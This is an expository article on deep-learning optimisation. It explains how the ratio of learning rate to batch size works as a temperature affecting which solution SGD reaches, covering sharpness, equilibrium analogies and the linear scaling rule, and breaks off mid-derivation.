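# Learning rate and batch size as a temperature that selects which solution training reaches

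## What do learning rate and batch size do, and why can training end in different solutions?

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that use numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the right answers. The learning rate (η) sets how far the weights move in each adjustment, and the batch size (B) sets how many examples are used to calculate it. Both affect how long training takes and how much it costs. They can also affect which network training produces, because a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. Researchers often summarize the effect on the final network with the ratio η/B, which they call a temperature by analogy with physics.

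### One step of training

A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, for instance by the average squared distance from the right answers. Write θ for the list of all weights and L(θ) for the average loss over the training examples. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of the same length that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats the update

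θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

many times over. If some weight has a gradient of 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, that weight falls by 0.3.

Full-batch gradient descent uses every training example for every update, which is slow when there are millions of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random batch of B examples, averages their gradients and takes a step in the opposite direction. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2021) uses "SGD" only for batches of one and calls the general version mini-batch SGD, but many authors use "SGD" for both. The difference between the batch's gradient and the full gradient is called gradient noise. It varies from batch to batch and tends to be smaller with larger batches.

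An epoch is one pass through the training data. With 50,000 examples, a batch size of 100 gives 500 updates per epoch and a batch size of 1,000 gives 50, so raising the batch size without changing the number of epochs reduces the number of updates. Language models use much larger batches. According to *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), the original training runs of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of openly released language models, used batches of 1,024 and 512 text sequences respectively, both about 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words).

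Most training runs modify the plain update. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the new one, so steps in a consistent direction build up and back-and-forth movements partly cancel. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, which in effect gives each weight its own learning rate.

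### Why the data do not settle the answer

Suppose there are only two training examples, input 0 with output 0 and input 1 with output 1. The functions y = x and y = x² both fit them perfectly, but at x = 2 the first gives 2 and the second gives 4. The training loss is zero for both, so it is no basis for choosing between them.

An overparameterised network, one with more weights than it needs to fit its data, has a great deal of this freedom. If it produces a single number per input, then fitting 1,000 examples exactly imposes 1,000 equations on its weights. With 10,000 weights, that typically leaves about 9,000 directions in which the weights can move without spoiling the fit. The lowest points of the loss therefore tend to form large connected surfaces. The point a run reaches on such a surface depends on where it started and the path it took, and so on the optimiser, the rule that turns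 gradients into updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the optimiser as selecting a path to one of many weight settings that fit the data. A preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure, rather than from an explicit term in the loss, is called implicit regularisation.

### Four meanings of "a different solution"

Two training runs can end in different solutions in at least four senses: the trained models can have different weights, compute different functions, use different internal algorithms, or behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. A result about one of these differences may not apply to the others.

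Different weights can compute exactly the same function, in which case no test of the network's outputs can tell them apart. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the list of weights changes but the output stays the same for every input. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Rescaling weights can also leave the output unchanged in networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 has no effect on the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many of these symmetries, including some inside the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

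A difference in function matters more, and two networks can differ in this way even when they score equally well. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate. They gave different optimisers the same initial weights and the same order of data. In eleven of twelve comparisons, forecasts from different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than forecasts from repeated runs of either optimiser alone. The forecasts differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. Stock fluctuations are so noisy that simple linear models did about as well as the networks, so different models can easily tie on this task. Differences in function may also shrink as models get larger, at least when the runs differ only by chance.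 Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. The models' predictions diverged sharply early in training, and only the larger models' predictions later moved back towards one another.

Two networks can also give the same answers but compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add numbers modulo 59, so totals wrap around like hours on a clock face. Some networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, a method the researchers call the Clock. Others use a method called the Pizza, which averages the two points and finds which slice of the circle's interior the midpoint falls in. Small changes in the training settings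 or the initial weights could switch a network from one method to the other.

How different these two methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of different solutions in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single image shows a network's output for every possible input. An open-ended evolutionary search produced one network that drew a skull, and SGD produced another that drew the same skull, but the neurons inside the two looked radically different.

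The last sense is a special case of a different function, in which the difference appears only on inputs unlike the training data. It has its own name because standard tests miss it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good test scores, and documents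 the problem in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and several other fields.

### Sharpness in a model with two weights

Much of the theory about learning rate and batch size concerns the shape of the loss around a solution, and a model with only two weights is enough to show what that means. Let the model multiply its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, so that its output is uvx. This is a two-layer network with one neuron per layer. Give it a single training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

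L = ½(uv − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever uv = 1. These points form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The network computes the same function, output = input, at every point on the hyperbola.

For a function of one variable, the second derivative measures curvature. For a function of many weights, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives for every pair of weights, measures it. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a particular set of mutually perpendicular directions, and the largest is the sharpness. In the two-weight model, the Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 2uv − 1 in the other two places. On the curve uv = 1, those two entries equal 1, so the determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix multiply to its determinant and add up to its diagonal sum, which here is u² + v², so one eigenvalue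 is 0 and the other is u² + v². *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves this result for a more general version of the model. The eigenvalue 0 is the curvature along the curve, where the loss stays flat, and the sharpness, u² + v², is the curvature straight across it.

Sharpness varies along the curve. It is 2 at u = v = 1 and 16.06 at u = 4, v = 0.25. Raising v by 0.1 at the first point increases the product uv to 1.1, for a loss of 0.005. The same change at the second point increases the product to 1.4, for a loss of 0.08, which is sixteen times as much. The first point is therefore called a flat minimum and the second a sharp one. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) points out that sharpness has no upper limit for losses of this form, since one weight can grow indefinitely while the other shrinks to keep their product fixed.

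Yet the network gives the same output for every input at both points. They are different solutions only in the first of the four senses, so a training method that tends to reach flat minima does not by that alone change what the network does. In larger networks, a change in sharpness may come with a change in function, but this needs separate evidence, as does the popular idea that flat minima perform better on new data.

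Weight decay is a simple example of something that favours some points on the curve over others. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that, with vanishingly small weight decay and unlimited training time, training first minimises the loss and then, with the loss held at that value, minimises the overall size of the weights. In the two-weight model that size, u² + v², equals the sharpness. Weight decay of this kind would slowly move the model down the curve from u = 4, v = 0.25 to u = v = 1, with almost no change in the loss.

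### Progress and selection

A training setting can affect both progress, meaning how fast or how far training goes, and selection, meaning which of several solutions with equal loss it reaches. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers have concentrated on progress and neglected selection. They trace this habit to convex optimisation, the study of bowl-shaped losses, where they say the optimiser affects only how fast training reaches a minimum. Neural networks have non-convex losses with many minima, and different optimisers can reach different ones.

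A convex loss can have a whole line of minima, so convexity does not guarantee that training always reaches the same solution. Take a model with weights a and b that outputs 2a + b on its one training example, with target 1, and start from a = b = 0. The gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b, so gradient descent moves a twice as far and ends at a = 0.4, b = 0.2 at any learning rate small enough to converge. Adam's rescaling cancels the factor of two, so it moves both weights equally and heads for a = b = ⅓. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but on a new input where the output is a alone, the first predicts 0.4 and the second 0.33. Here the choice of optimiser affects which solution training reaches, while the learning rate affects only its progress. With the loss ½(uv − 1)², the direction of the gradient changes during training, so longer steps trace a different path and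 can end at a different point on the curve of minima. Gradient descent also cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

The same split between optimisers appears in larger problems. For the task of reconstructing a 40-by-40 matrix from partial information, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that Adam and similar methods reached solutions of higher rank (built from more independent patterns) than gradient descent did, and recovered the true matrix less well. In language models, *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an update rule that favours agreement between the gradients from different sources of text. The resulting model, with 3 billion weights, ended at nearly the same pretraining loss as an ordinary one, but with up to 15% better accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These results establish that the choice of optimiser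 affects which solution training reaches, but they don't show how much the learning rate and batch size can affect it.

Some effects of batch size seem to reflect little more than how far training has progressed. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a language-model run in which the batch size grew during training. This run needed 43% fewer updates than one with a small fixed batch and finished with a very slightly lower loss, and tests on other tasks found no sign of harm. A run with a large batch throughout needed 75% fewer updates than the small-batch run but finished with a higher loss. If the large-batch model had done worse on some task, the obvious explanation would be that its training had not progressed as far.

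To separate the two, experimenters have to compare networks at equal loss, and even that may not be enough. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that language models tend to keep improving at downstream tasks after their pretraining loss has levelled off. The weights keep moving among solutions of nearly equal loss, so a run with more updates has more time to drift. At a fixed number of epochs, a small batch means more updates as well as more noise, and matching only the final loss does not show whether the updates or the noise made the difference.

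## In what sense is their ratio a temperature?

Temperature in physics measures the strength of random thermal motion. When a tiny particle floats in a liquid, forces pull it towards places of low energy while molecules knock it about, and they knock it harder when the liquid is hotter. In SGD, the gradient pulls the weights towards low loss while the random choice of batch knocks them about. A short calculation shows that, if the steps are small, the strength of these knocks depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio, T = η/B. Temperature in physics also determines how often a system in equilibrium visits each of its states, but T does the same in SGD only under conditions that neural networks seldom meet.

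### From SGD to a stochastic differential equation

The gradient of one randomly chosen example equals the full gradient plus an error with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Averaging over B independently chosen examples divides the covariance by B. Each update therefore moves the weights by −η∇L(θ) plus a random step with covariance η²Σ/B.

Over n updates, few enough that the gradient and Σ barely change, the gradient steps add up to −nη∇L. The random steps are independent, so their covariances add up to nη²Σ/B. If we measure time by t = nη, the sum of the learning rates, instead of by the number of updates, the gradient part becomes −t∇L and the covariance of the random part becomes t(η/B)Σ. The learning rate and batch size then appear only as the ratio η/B.

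For example, suppose a weight's single-example gradients have variance 1. Ten updates with η = 0.1 and B = 100 give a random displacement with variance 10 × 0.1²/100 = 0.001. Five updates with η = 0.2 and B = 200 cover the same time, t = 1, and give 5 × 0.2²/200 = 0.001 again.

For small steps, SGD therefore resembles the stochastic differential equation

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ^½ dW,

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The resemblance is never exact, because shrinking η at a fixed ratio would eventually require batches of less than one example. It also requires roughly Gaussian noise. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, checked this for one weight of an untrained network. The gradients from single examples had a distribution with two peaks, but averages over 30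 examples already came close to a bell curve.

Smith and Le measure noise strength as g ≈ ηN/B, where N is the number of training examples. The extra factor of N appears because they sum the loss over the training set instead of averaging it, which makes every gradient N times as large. The exact expression, η(N/B − 1), falls to zero when the batch contains the whole training set. Momentum also multiplies g by 1/(1 − m), where m is the fraction of the previous step that carries over, so the common setting m = 0.9 makes the noise ten times as strong as it would be without momentum at the same η and B.

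They expected test accuracy to peak at some intermediate value of g, because the gradient favours deep minima and the noise favours broad ones. If that value stays the same as η and N change, the best batch size should grow in proportion to each. They tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons and, in most runs, 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over a hundredfold range, although accuracy dropped at every batch size once η exceeded about 3. It also grew in proportion to N for training sets above about 20,000 images.

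This is good evidence that η/B matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Smith and Le trained for 10,000/η updates when they varied η and for 10,000 updates when they varied N. In both cases, a batch size that keeps g constant also keeps the number of passes through the data constant. An ideal number of passes would therefore produce the same proportionality, though this explanation is less likely because test accuracy tended to level off with long training. The advantage of small batches also shrank considerably when Smith and Le added a penalty on large weights.

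### One weight near a minimum

The noise keeps the weights from settling exactly at a minimum, and in the simplest case the size of the remaining fluctuations has an exact formula. Take one weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, and let the single-example gradients have variance σ². Each update replaces w with (1 − ηh)w − ηξ, where ξ is the batch's gradient error and has variance σ²/B. After many updates the variance v of the weight stops changing, so it must satisfy

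v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ²/B.

Solving for v gives

v = ησ² / (Bh(2 − ηh)).

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive this formula and a version for many weights without assuming small steps or Gaussian noise. The single-weight formula holds only if η is below 2/h, since otherwise the weight diverges. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) obtains the same condition for many weights, with sharpness replacing h, and recovers the continuous-time result when η times the sharpness is small.

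The fluctuations raise the average loss by ½hv, which is ησ²/(2B(2 − ηh)). When ηh is small, this is approximately

ησ²/(4B),

whatever the curvature. A steeper bowl keeps the weight closer to the bottom, but each displacement costs more loss, and the two effects cancel. With η = 0.1, B = 10 and σ² = 1, the approximation gives 0.0025. The exact value is 0.0026 for a curvature of 1 and 0.0031 for a curvature of 4. At a curvature of 15 it is 0.01, four times the approximation, because ηh is now 1.5 and the weight overshoots the minimum at every step.

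Physicists call this cancellation equipartition. In thermal equilibrium, a mass on a spring has an average potential energy of half the temperature (measured in units of energy), whether the spring is stiff or slack. If τ stands for the corresponding quantity in SGD, then ½τ = ησ²/(4B), so

τ = ησ²/(2B).

Strictly speaking, the counterpart of physical temperature is ½Tσ², not T itself. The learning rate and batch size set only T, while the noise variance σ² depends on the data, the network and the current weights.

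### What a thermal equilibrium would imply

If the gradient noise had the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, the stochastic differential equation would be the Langevin equation, which describes the particle in the liquid. After enough time, the probability of finding the weights near θ would be proportional to exp(−L(θ)/τ). At a low τ, nearly all the probability would lie close to the lowest loss. At a higher τ, a large region of slightly higher loss could hold more probability than a small region of lower loss.

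For example, a loss might have two quadratic basins, one narrow and one wide. The narrow one has four times the curvature of the wide one in ten directions and the same curvature in all the others, and its minimum loss is 0.01 lower. A basin's width in a direction with curvature h is proportional to √(τ/h), so the narrow basin is half as wide in ten directions and has 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of the volume. Its lower loss multiplies its relative probability by exp(0.01/τ). The two effects cancel when 0.01/τ = ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93, or τ ≈ 0.0014. The weights are about 470,000 times as likely to be in the narrow basin at τ = 0.0005, but about 380 times as likely to be in the wide one at τ = 0.01. With σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, the wide basin is more likely for batch sizes below about 35.

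Physicists describe the same trade-off with free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy. The entropy here measures how widely the weights are spread. Thermal equilibrium is the distribution with the lowest free energy.

If the two basins had the same lowest loss, training would be 1,024 times as likely to be in the wide one at every temperature, because raising τ enlarges the region explored in each basin by the same factor. In a true equilibrium, more noise favours wide basins only by reducing the effect of differences in loss. If noisier runs also end up more often in the flatter of two minima with equal loss, some other property of SGD must be responsible, such as noise that varies across weight space.

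The equilibrium formula also links SGD to Bayesian statistics. When the loss is the average negative log-probability of the data (with any prior included), the posterior, which is the probability of each setting of the weights given the data, is proportional to exp(−NL). This is the equilibrium distribution with τ = 1/N. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) asked which learning rate brings SGD closest to the posterior. Assuming small steps, a quadratic loss and Gaussian noise with constant covariance, they found that η/B should equal 2 divided by N times the average noise variance per weight. For 50,000 examples and an average variance of 1, the ratio is 0.00004, which corresponds to a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 2,500. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the measured spread of the weights closely matched their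 prediction.

### How gradient noise differs from heat

Linear regression is a favourable case because it has one minimum and a quadratic loss. In neural networks, the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the gradient covariance of three small image classifiers. Its rank was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so the noise had practically no effect in at least 98% of independent directions. The pattern of variances hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end.

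Equipartition fails when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Under the assumptions of Mandt and colleagues, the total excess loss is still T/4 times the sum of the noise variances, and the curvature still cancels. But each eigenvector of the Hessian contributes in proportion to the noise along it, so each has in effect its own temperature. Mandt and colleagues compare the noise covariance to a matrix-valued temperature.

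Near a well-fitted minimum, researchers often approximate the noise covariance as proportional to the Hessian. Liu and colleagues use this approximation but call it somewhat crude. Under this approximation, small steps spread the weights equally in all directions, whatever the curvature. A direction with ten times the curvature then contributes ten times the excess loss, whereas in thermal equilibrium all directions would contribute equally.

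Chaudhari and Soatto describe the long-run distribution of SGD as exp(−2Φ/T), where Φ is a function that depends on the network and data but not on η or B. They show that Φ matches the loss, up to a constant factor, only if the noise is equal in all directions. For two independent weights with curvatures h₁ and h₂ and constant noise variances σ₁² and σ₂²,

Φ = h₁w₁²/(2σ₁²) + h₂w₂²/(2σ₂²).

If the noise variances are proportional to the curvatures, Φ is a round bowl even where the loss is a narrow valley. The ratio η/B still sets how far the weights spread, but the shape of that spread follows Φ rather than the loss.

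A system in thermal equilibrium also makes every movement as often as its reverse, so it has no preferred direction of circulation. Chaudhari and Soatto argued that SGD lacks this property and that its most likely paths run in closed loops. Near a quadratic minimum with constant noise, circulation requires that the directions of strong and weak noise do not line up with the Hessian's directions of high and low curvature. Unequal noise alone is not enough. The example with two independent weights has no circulation, whatever the variances.

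To look for loops, they trained a small network on tiny images of digits for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each one. The changes from epoch to epoch contained slow oscillations, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods. The full gradient also remained large. These results rule out simple Brownian motion but are less decisive about loops, because a weight in a very shallow bowl drifts back so slowly that it also stays correlated for a long time, even without looping.

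The noise can also disappear at the solution if the network fits every example perfectly, because each example's gradient is zero there. Suppose each example has loss ½aw², with its own value of a. Every example then has its minimum at w = 0, and the gradient error is proportional to w. With a small enough learning rate, w converges to 0 and stops fluctuating, even though η/B never changes. The formula ησ²/(4B) remains correct because σ² also falls to zero.

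Some losses have no equilibrium. With the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)², the curve of perfect solutions extends to infinity. The integral of exp(−L/τ) over all u and v is infinite, so the formula cannot define probabilities at any temperature. Weight decay fixes this by making the loss grow along the curve.

### Measuring a temperature in trained networks

Two studies from 2025 tested the thermal description on image classifiers. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured a temperature instead of assuming that η/B provides one. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, at many learning rates. Each run lasted 1.6 million updates, with a batch size of 128 and a weight vector of fixed length. For each learning rate, they recorded the average loss and estimated the entropy of the weights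 once both had levelled off. They then used the definition of temperature from physics, taking it as the slope of loss against entropy, or how much the loss rises for each unit of extra entropy.

This choice guarantees that each run sits at a minimum of free energy, at least compared with runs at other learning rates, so the real test was whether the resulting temperature would be well defined over a broad range and rise steadily with the learning rate. Both held in a network too small to fit all its training images. The researchers excluded runs at the smallest learning rates, which had not settled, and at the largest, where the weights wandered almost at random.

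A network with eight times as many channels, which could fit all the images, behaved similarly for learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower learning rates, its loss and entropy kept falling and the measured temperature decayed towards zero. The researchers attribute this to gradient noise that fades as the network approaches a perfect fit. The noise faded more slowly than in their idealised example. With all 50,000 images, the single-example gradients shrank more slowly than the full gradient, but the two rates were closer with smaller training sets.

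In these runs, T stays constant while the measured temperature disappears. The runs don't show that η/B is the right combination, because the batch size was always 128. The entropy estimates may also be biased, because the researchers estimated the spread of a very large number of weights from 1,000 snapshots.

The second study, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025), added pressure and volume to the analogy. It concerns scale-invariant networks, in which normalisation layers make the output depend on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length. In these networks, every gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step lengthens the vector. Weight decay shortens it, and the length settles where the two effects balance.

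The researchers treat the strength of weight decay as pressure and half the squared length of the weight vector as volume. If the noise is equal in all directions along the sphere of possible weight directions, the weight directions follow a thermal distribution with the loss as the energy. Pressure times volume is then proportional to temperature, as in an ideal gas.

In this account, the temperature at a constant learning rate is proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the noise variance. If that variance falls as 1/B, the temperature is proportional to √(ηλ/B) rather than η/B, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. It therefore depends as strongly on weight decay as on the learning rate. Quadrupling the learning rate only doubles the temperature, because the weight vector also grows longer, so each step changes its direction less.

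Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues ran their main test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, narrowed to 43,692 weights. They chose a small network partly because noise vanishes in overparameterised ones. After a million updates on CIFAR-10, the length of the weight vector closely matched the prediction, except when the learning rate and weight decay were both large. They also tested a Maxwell relation, a thermodynamic identity that here links the effect of the learning rate on entropy to the effect of weight decay. After smoothing, the measurements satisfied it to within about 3%.

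That agreement is weaker evidence for thermodynamics than it looks. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying the learning rate by a number c, dividing the weight decay by c and starting with weights √c times as long gives exactly the same run, with the weights √c times as long throughout. This symmetry is enough to produce the Maxwell relation, whatever distribution the weights settle into. A more direct test would check whether SGD minimises free energy, but the researchers could not do this for real networks. Because the noise is unequal, the energy in their theory is an unknown function like Chaudhari and Soatto's Φ instead of the loss. The noise variance, which the theory treats as constant, also changed with the training settings.

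### Very flat minima and slow equilibrium

Even with steady noise, the formula ησ²/(4B) depends on the loss being quadratic near its minimum. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, proved that when the loss rises more slowly, as the m-th power of the distance from the minimum with m > 2, the spread of the weights scales as η^(1/m). Dividing the learning rate by 16 therefore narrows the spread to a quarter at a quadratic minimum but only to half at a fourth-power one.

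The distribution also stops being a bell curve. In one of their examples, SGD estimates the median of a distribution whose density is zero there, so the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from it. The rescaled position z then has a density proportional to exp(−2z⁴), which has a flatter top and thinner tails than a bell curve. With a single weight and constant noise, this is still a thermal distribution of the form exp(−L/τ), but the average excess loss is τ/4 instead of τ/2. Singular learning theory extends this kind of calculation to complicated minima in many dimensions.

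The proof covers convex losses with a single minimum, and for flat minima it requires the noise to persist at the minimum. It therefore doesn't apply to a network that fits its data perfectly. But it shows that equipartition fails at very flat minima even when the thermal formula holds.

Flat directions also take longer to reach equilibrium. At a quadratic minimum, the effect of a weight's starting value fades over roughly 1/(ηh) updates, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. With η = 0.1, that is 10 updates for a curvature of 1 and a million for a curvature of 0.00001. For a loss that grows as the fourth power, Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the settling time grows as 1/η³, compared with 1/η in the quadratic case. The learning rate also usually falls during training, so the distribution the weights are approaching keeps changing.

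Moving between basins can take far longer still. The time that noise needs to push the weights over a barrier typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. If a barrier of height 0.05 separates the two basins in the earlier example, the exponential factor at τ = 0.0014 is exp(0.05/0.0014), or more than 10¹⁵. No training run is long enough to reach the equilibrium odds between these basins. Which basin the weights end up in would depend on the early part of training, before they are trapped, and Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail in that phase.

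Physicists also use η/B as a temperature without claiming that training reaches equilibrium. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, describe networks in training as non-equilibrium systems and draw a phase diagram, a map of the conditions under which a system behaves in different ways. One axis is η/B, and the other is based on the size of the initial weights. They trained one layer of a small network to imitate another network, repeating each setting 100 times. When the initial weights were small, training succeeded at low η/B and broke down at a ratio of about 1, where random fluctuations dominated. But every run used a batch size of 4, so a ratio of 1 meant a learning rate of 4. Steps that large might cause a breakdown even without noise, and only runs with different batch sizes could separate the two explanations.

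## Can a larger batch be offset by a larger learning rate?

If the strength of the noise depends only on η/B, a run with batches of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1 should behave like one with batches of 4,000 and a learning rate of 0.4. Under the linear scaling rule, which generalises this, the learning rate is increased by the same factor as the batch size. The rule is useful because many processors can share the work of a large batch, which shortens training. With SGD it works over a wide range of batch sizes, up to a limit that depends on the network, the data and the stage of training. Adam needs a different rule, in which the learning rate grows roughly with the square root of the batch size.

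### The linear scaling rule

Two runs with the same η/B have the same stochastic differential equation. They also cover the same training time in each epoch, because one pass through N examples takes N/B updates and each update advances time by η, for a total of Nη/B.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that some early work on SGD arrived at a square-root rule instead. The noise in a single update has covariance η²Σ/B, which stays the same if η grows in proportion to √B. But this reasoning leaves out the number of updates. Going from B = 100 and η = 0.1 to B = 400 and η = 0.2 leaves the noise per update unchanged. For every 400 examples, though, the small-batch run makes four updates and the large-batch run makes one, so the large-batch run gets a quarter of the noise covariance and half the movement along the gradient.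 If the large-batch run uses η = 0.4, both quantities match those of the small-batch run.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, justified the linear rule without mentioning temperature. They compared k small updates, each on its own batch, with a single update on all the same examples. If the weights move so little during the small updates that each example's gradient barely changes, those updates add up to one update on the combined batch with k times the learning rate.

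They tested the rule by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Accuracy stayed the same as the batch grew from 256 images to 8,192, and the training curves nearly matched. Training took one hour on 256 processors instead of 29 hours on eight. Accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 8,000 images per batch.

The argument fails early in training, when the network and its gradients change quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore used warmup: they started at the small-batch learning rate and raised it a little at every update, reaching the full value after five epochs. Holding the rate low for five epochs and then jumping to the full value did not work as well, because the jump could make the training error spike.

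Goyal and colleagues also had to stop the batch size from changing the loss function. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using their mean and variance over a batch, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch. They computed these statistics over groups of 32 images, however large the whole batch was.

The ImageNet result supports the linear rule more than it supports the idea of a temperature. Matching the total movement along the gradient might be enough to reproduce a training curve even if the noise had no effect on it.

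A larger batch size can also replace a lower learning rate within a single run. Training usually ends with annealing, in which the learning rate falls, lowering the temperature. Increasing the batch size lowers the temperature too. In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2018), Smith, Le and two co-authors increased the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate. They reached the same test accuracy after the same number of epochs, with fewer updates, and trained ResNet-50 to 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet in under 30 minutes.

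Growing the batch is an imperfect substitute for lowering the learning rate. When batches are a large part of the training set and no example appears twice in a batch, the noise strength is proportional to η(N/B − 1). With 50,000 examples, growing the batch from 5,000 to 25,000 cuts the noise by a factor of nine, while dividing the learning rate by five cuts it by a factor of five. Growing the batch also leaves the learning rate unchanged, so any effects of large steps that don't depend on noise remain, such as the 2/η limit on sharpness.

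### Where large steps break the equivalence

The formula for the variance of one weight near a minimum shows the linear rule failing. In terms of the temperature T = η/B, the variance is

v = Tσ² / (h(2 − ηh)),

where h is the curvature and σ² is the variance of single-example gradients. If only T mattered, η would not appear on its own. Take h = σ = 1 and keep T at 0.01:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Variance of the weight |
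|---|---|---|
| Very small steps (limit) | – | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0053 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.0056 |
| 1.6 | 160 | 0.025 |

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size from the first real run changes the variance by about 6%. Multiplying both by 16 makes the variance almost five times as large, and at a learning rate of 2 the weight no longer settles. In a network whose curvature differs by direction, the linear rule therefore fails first in the steepest directions.

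This formula assumes that every batch has the same curvature, which is a poor assumption for very small batches. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, worked out the exact fluctuations for linear regression with noisy labels, where the curvature varies from batch to batch. For a single weight whose inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1, their result reduces to

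v = Tσ² / (2 − 2T − η),

with σ² now the variance of the label noise. At T = 0.01 the extra term hardly matters. At T = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 with batches of one gives a variance of σ², twice the value that the formula approaches for very small steps at the same temperature. Doubling both settings makes the denominator zero, so the variance has no finite value. The linear rule can thus fail between a batch of one and a batch of two if the temperature is high enough.

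Neural networks seldom have formulas this simple, but Li, Malladi and Arora found a condition that a network must meet for the linear rule to hold. They published it in 2021 in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations*. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a scale-invariant network, where gradient steps lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. Write G for the full gradient, tr(Σ) for the total variance of single-example gradients over all weights, and λ for the strength of weight decay. On average, one update adds η²(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B) to the squared length R, and weight decay removes about 2ηλR. The two balance when

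R = (η|G|² + T tr(Σ)) / (2λ).

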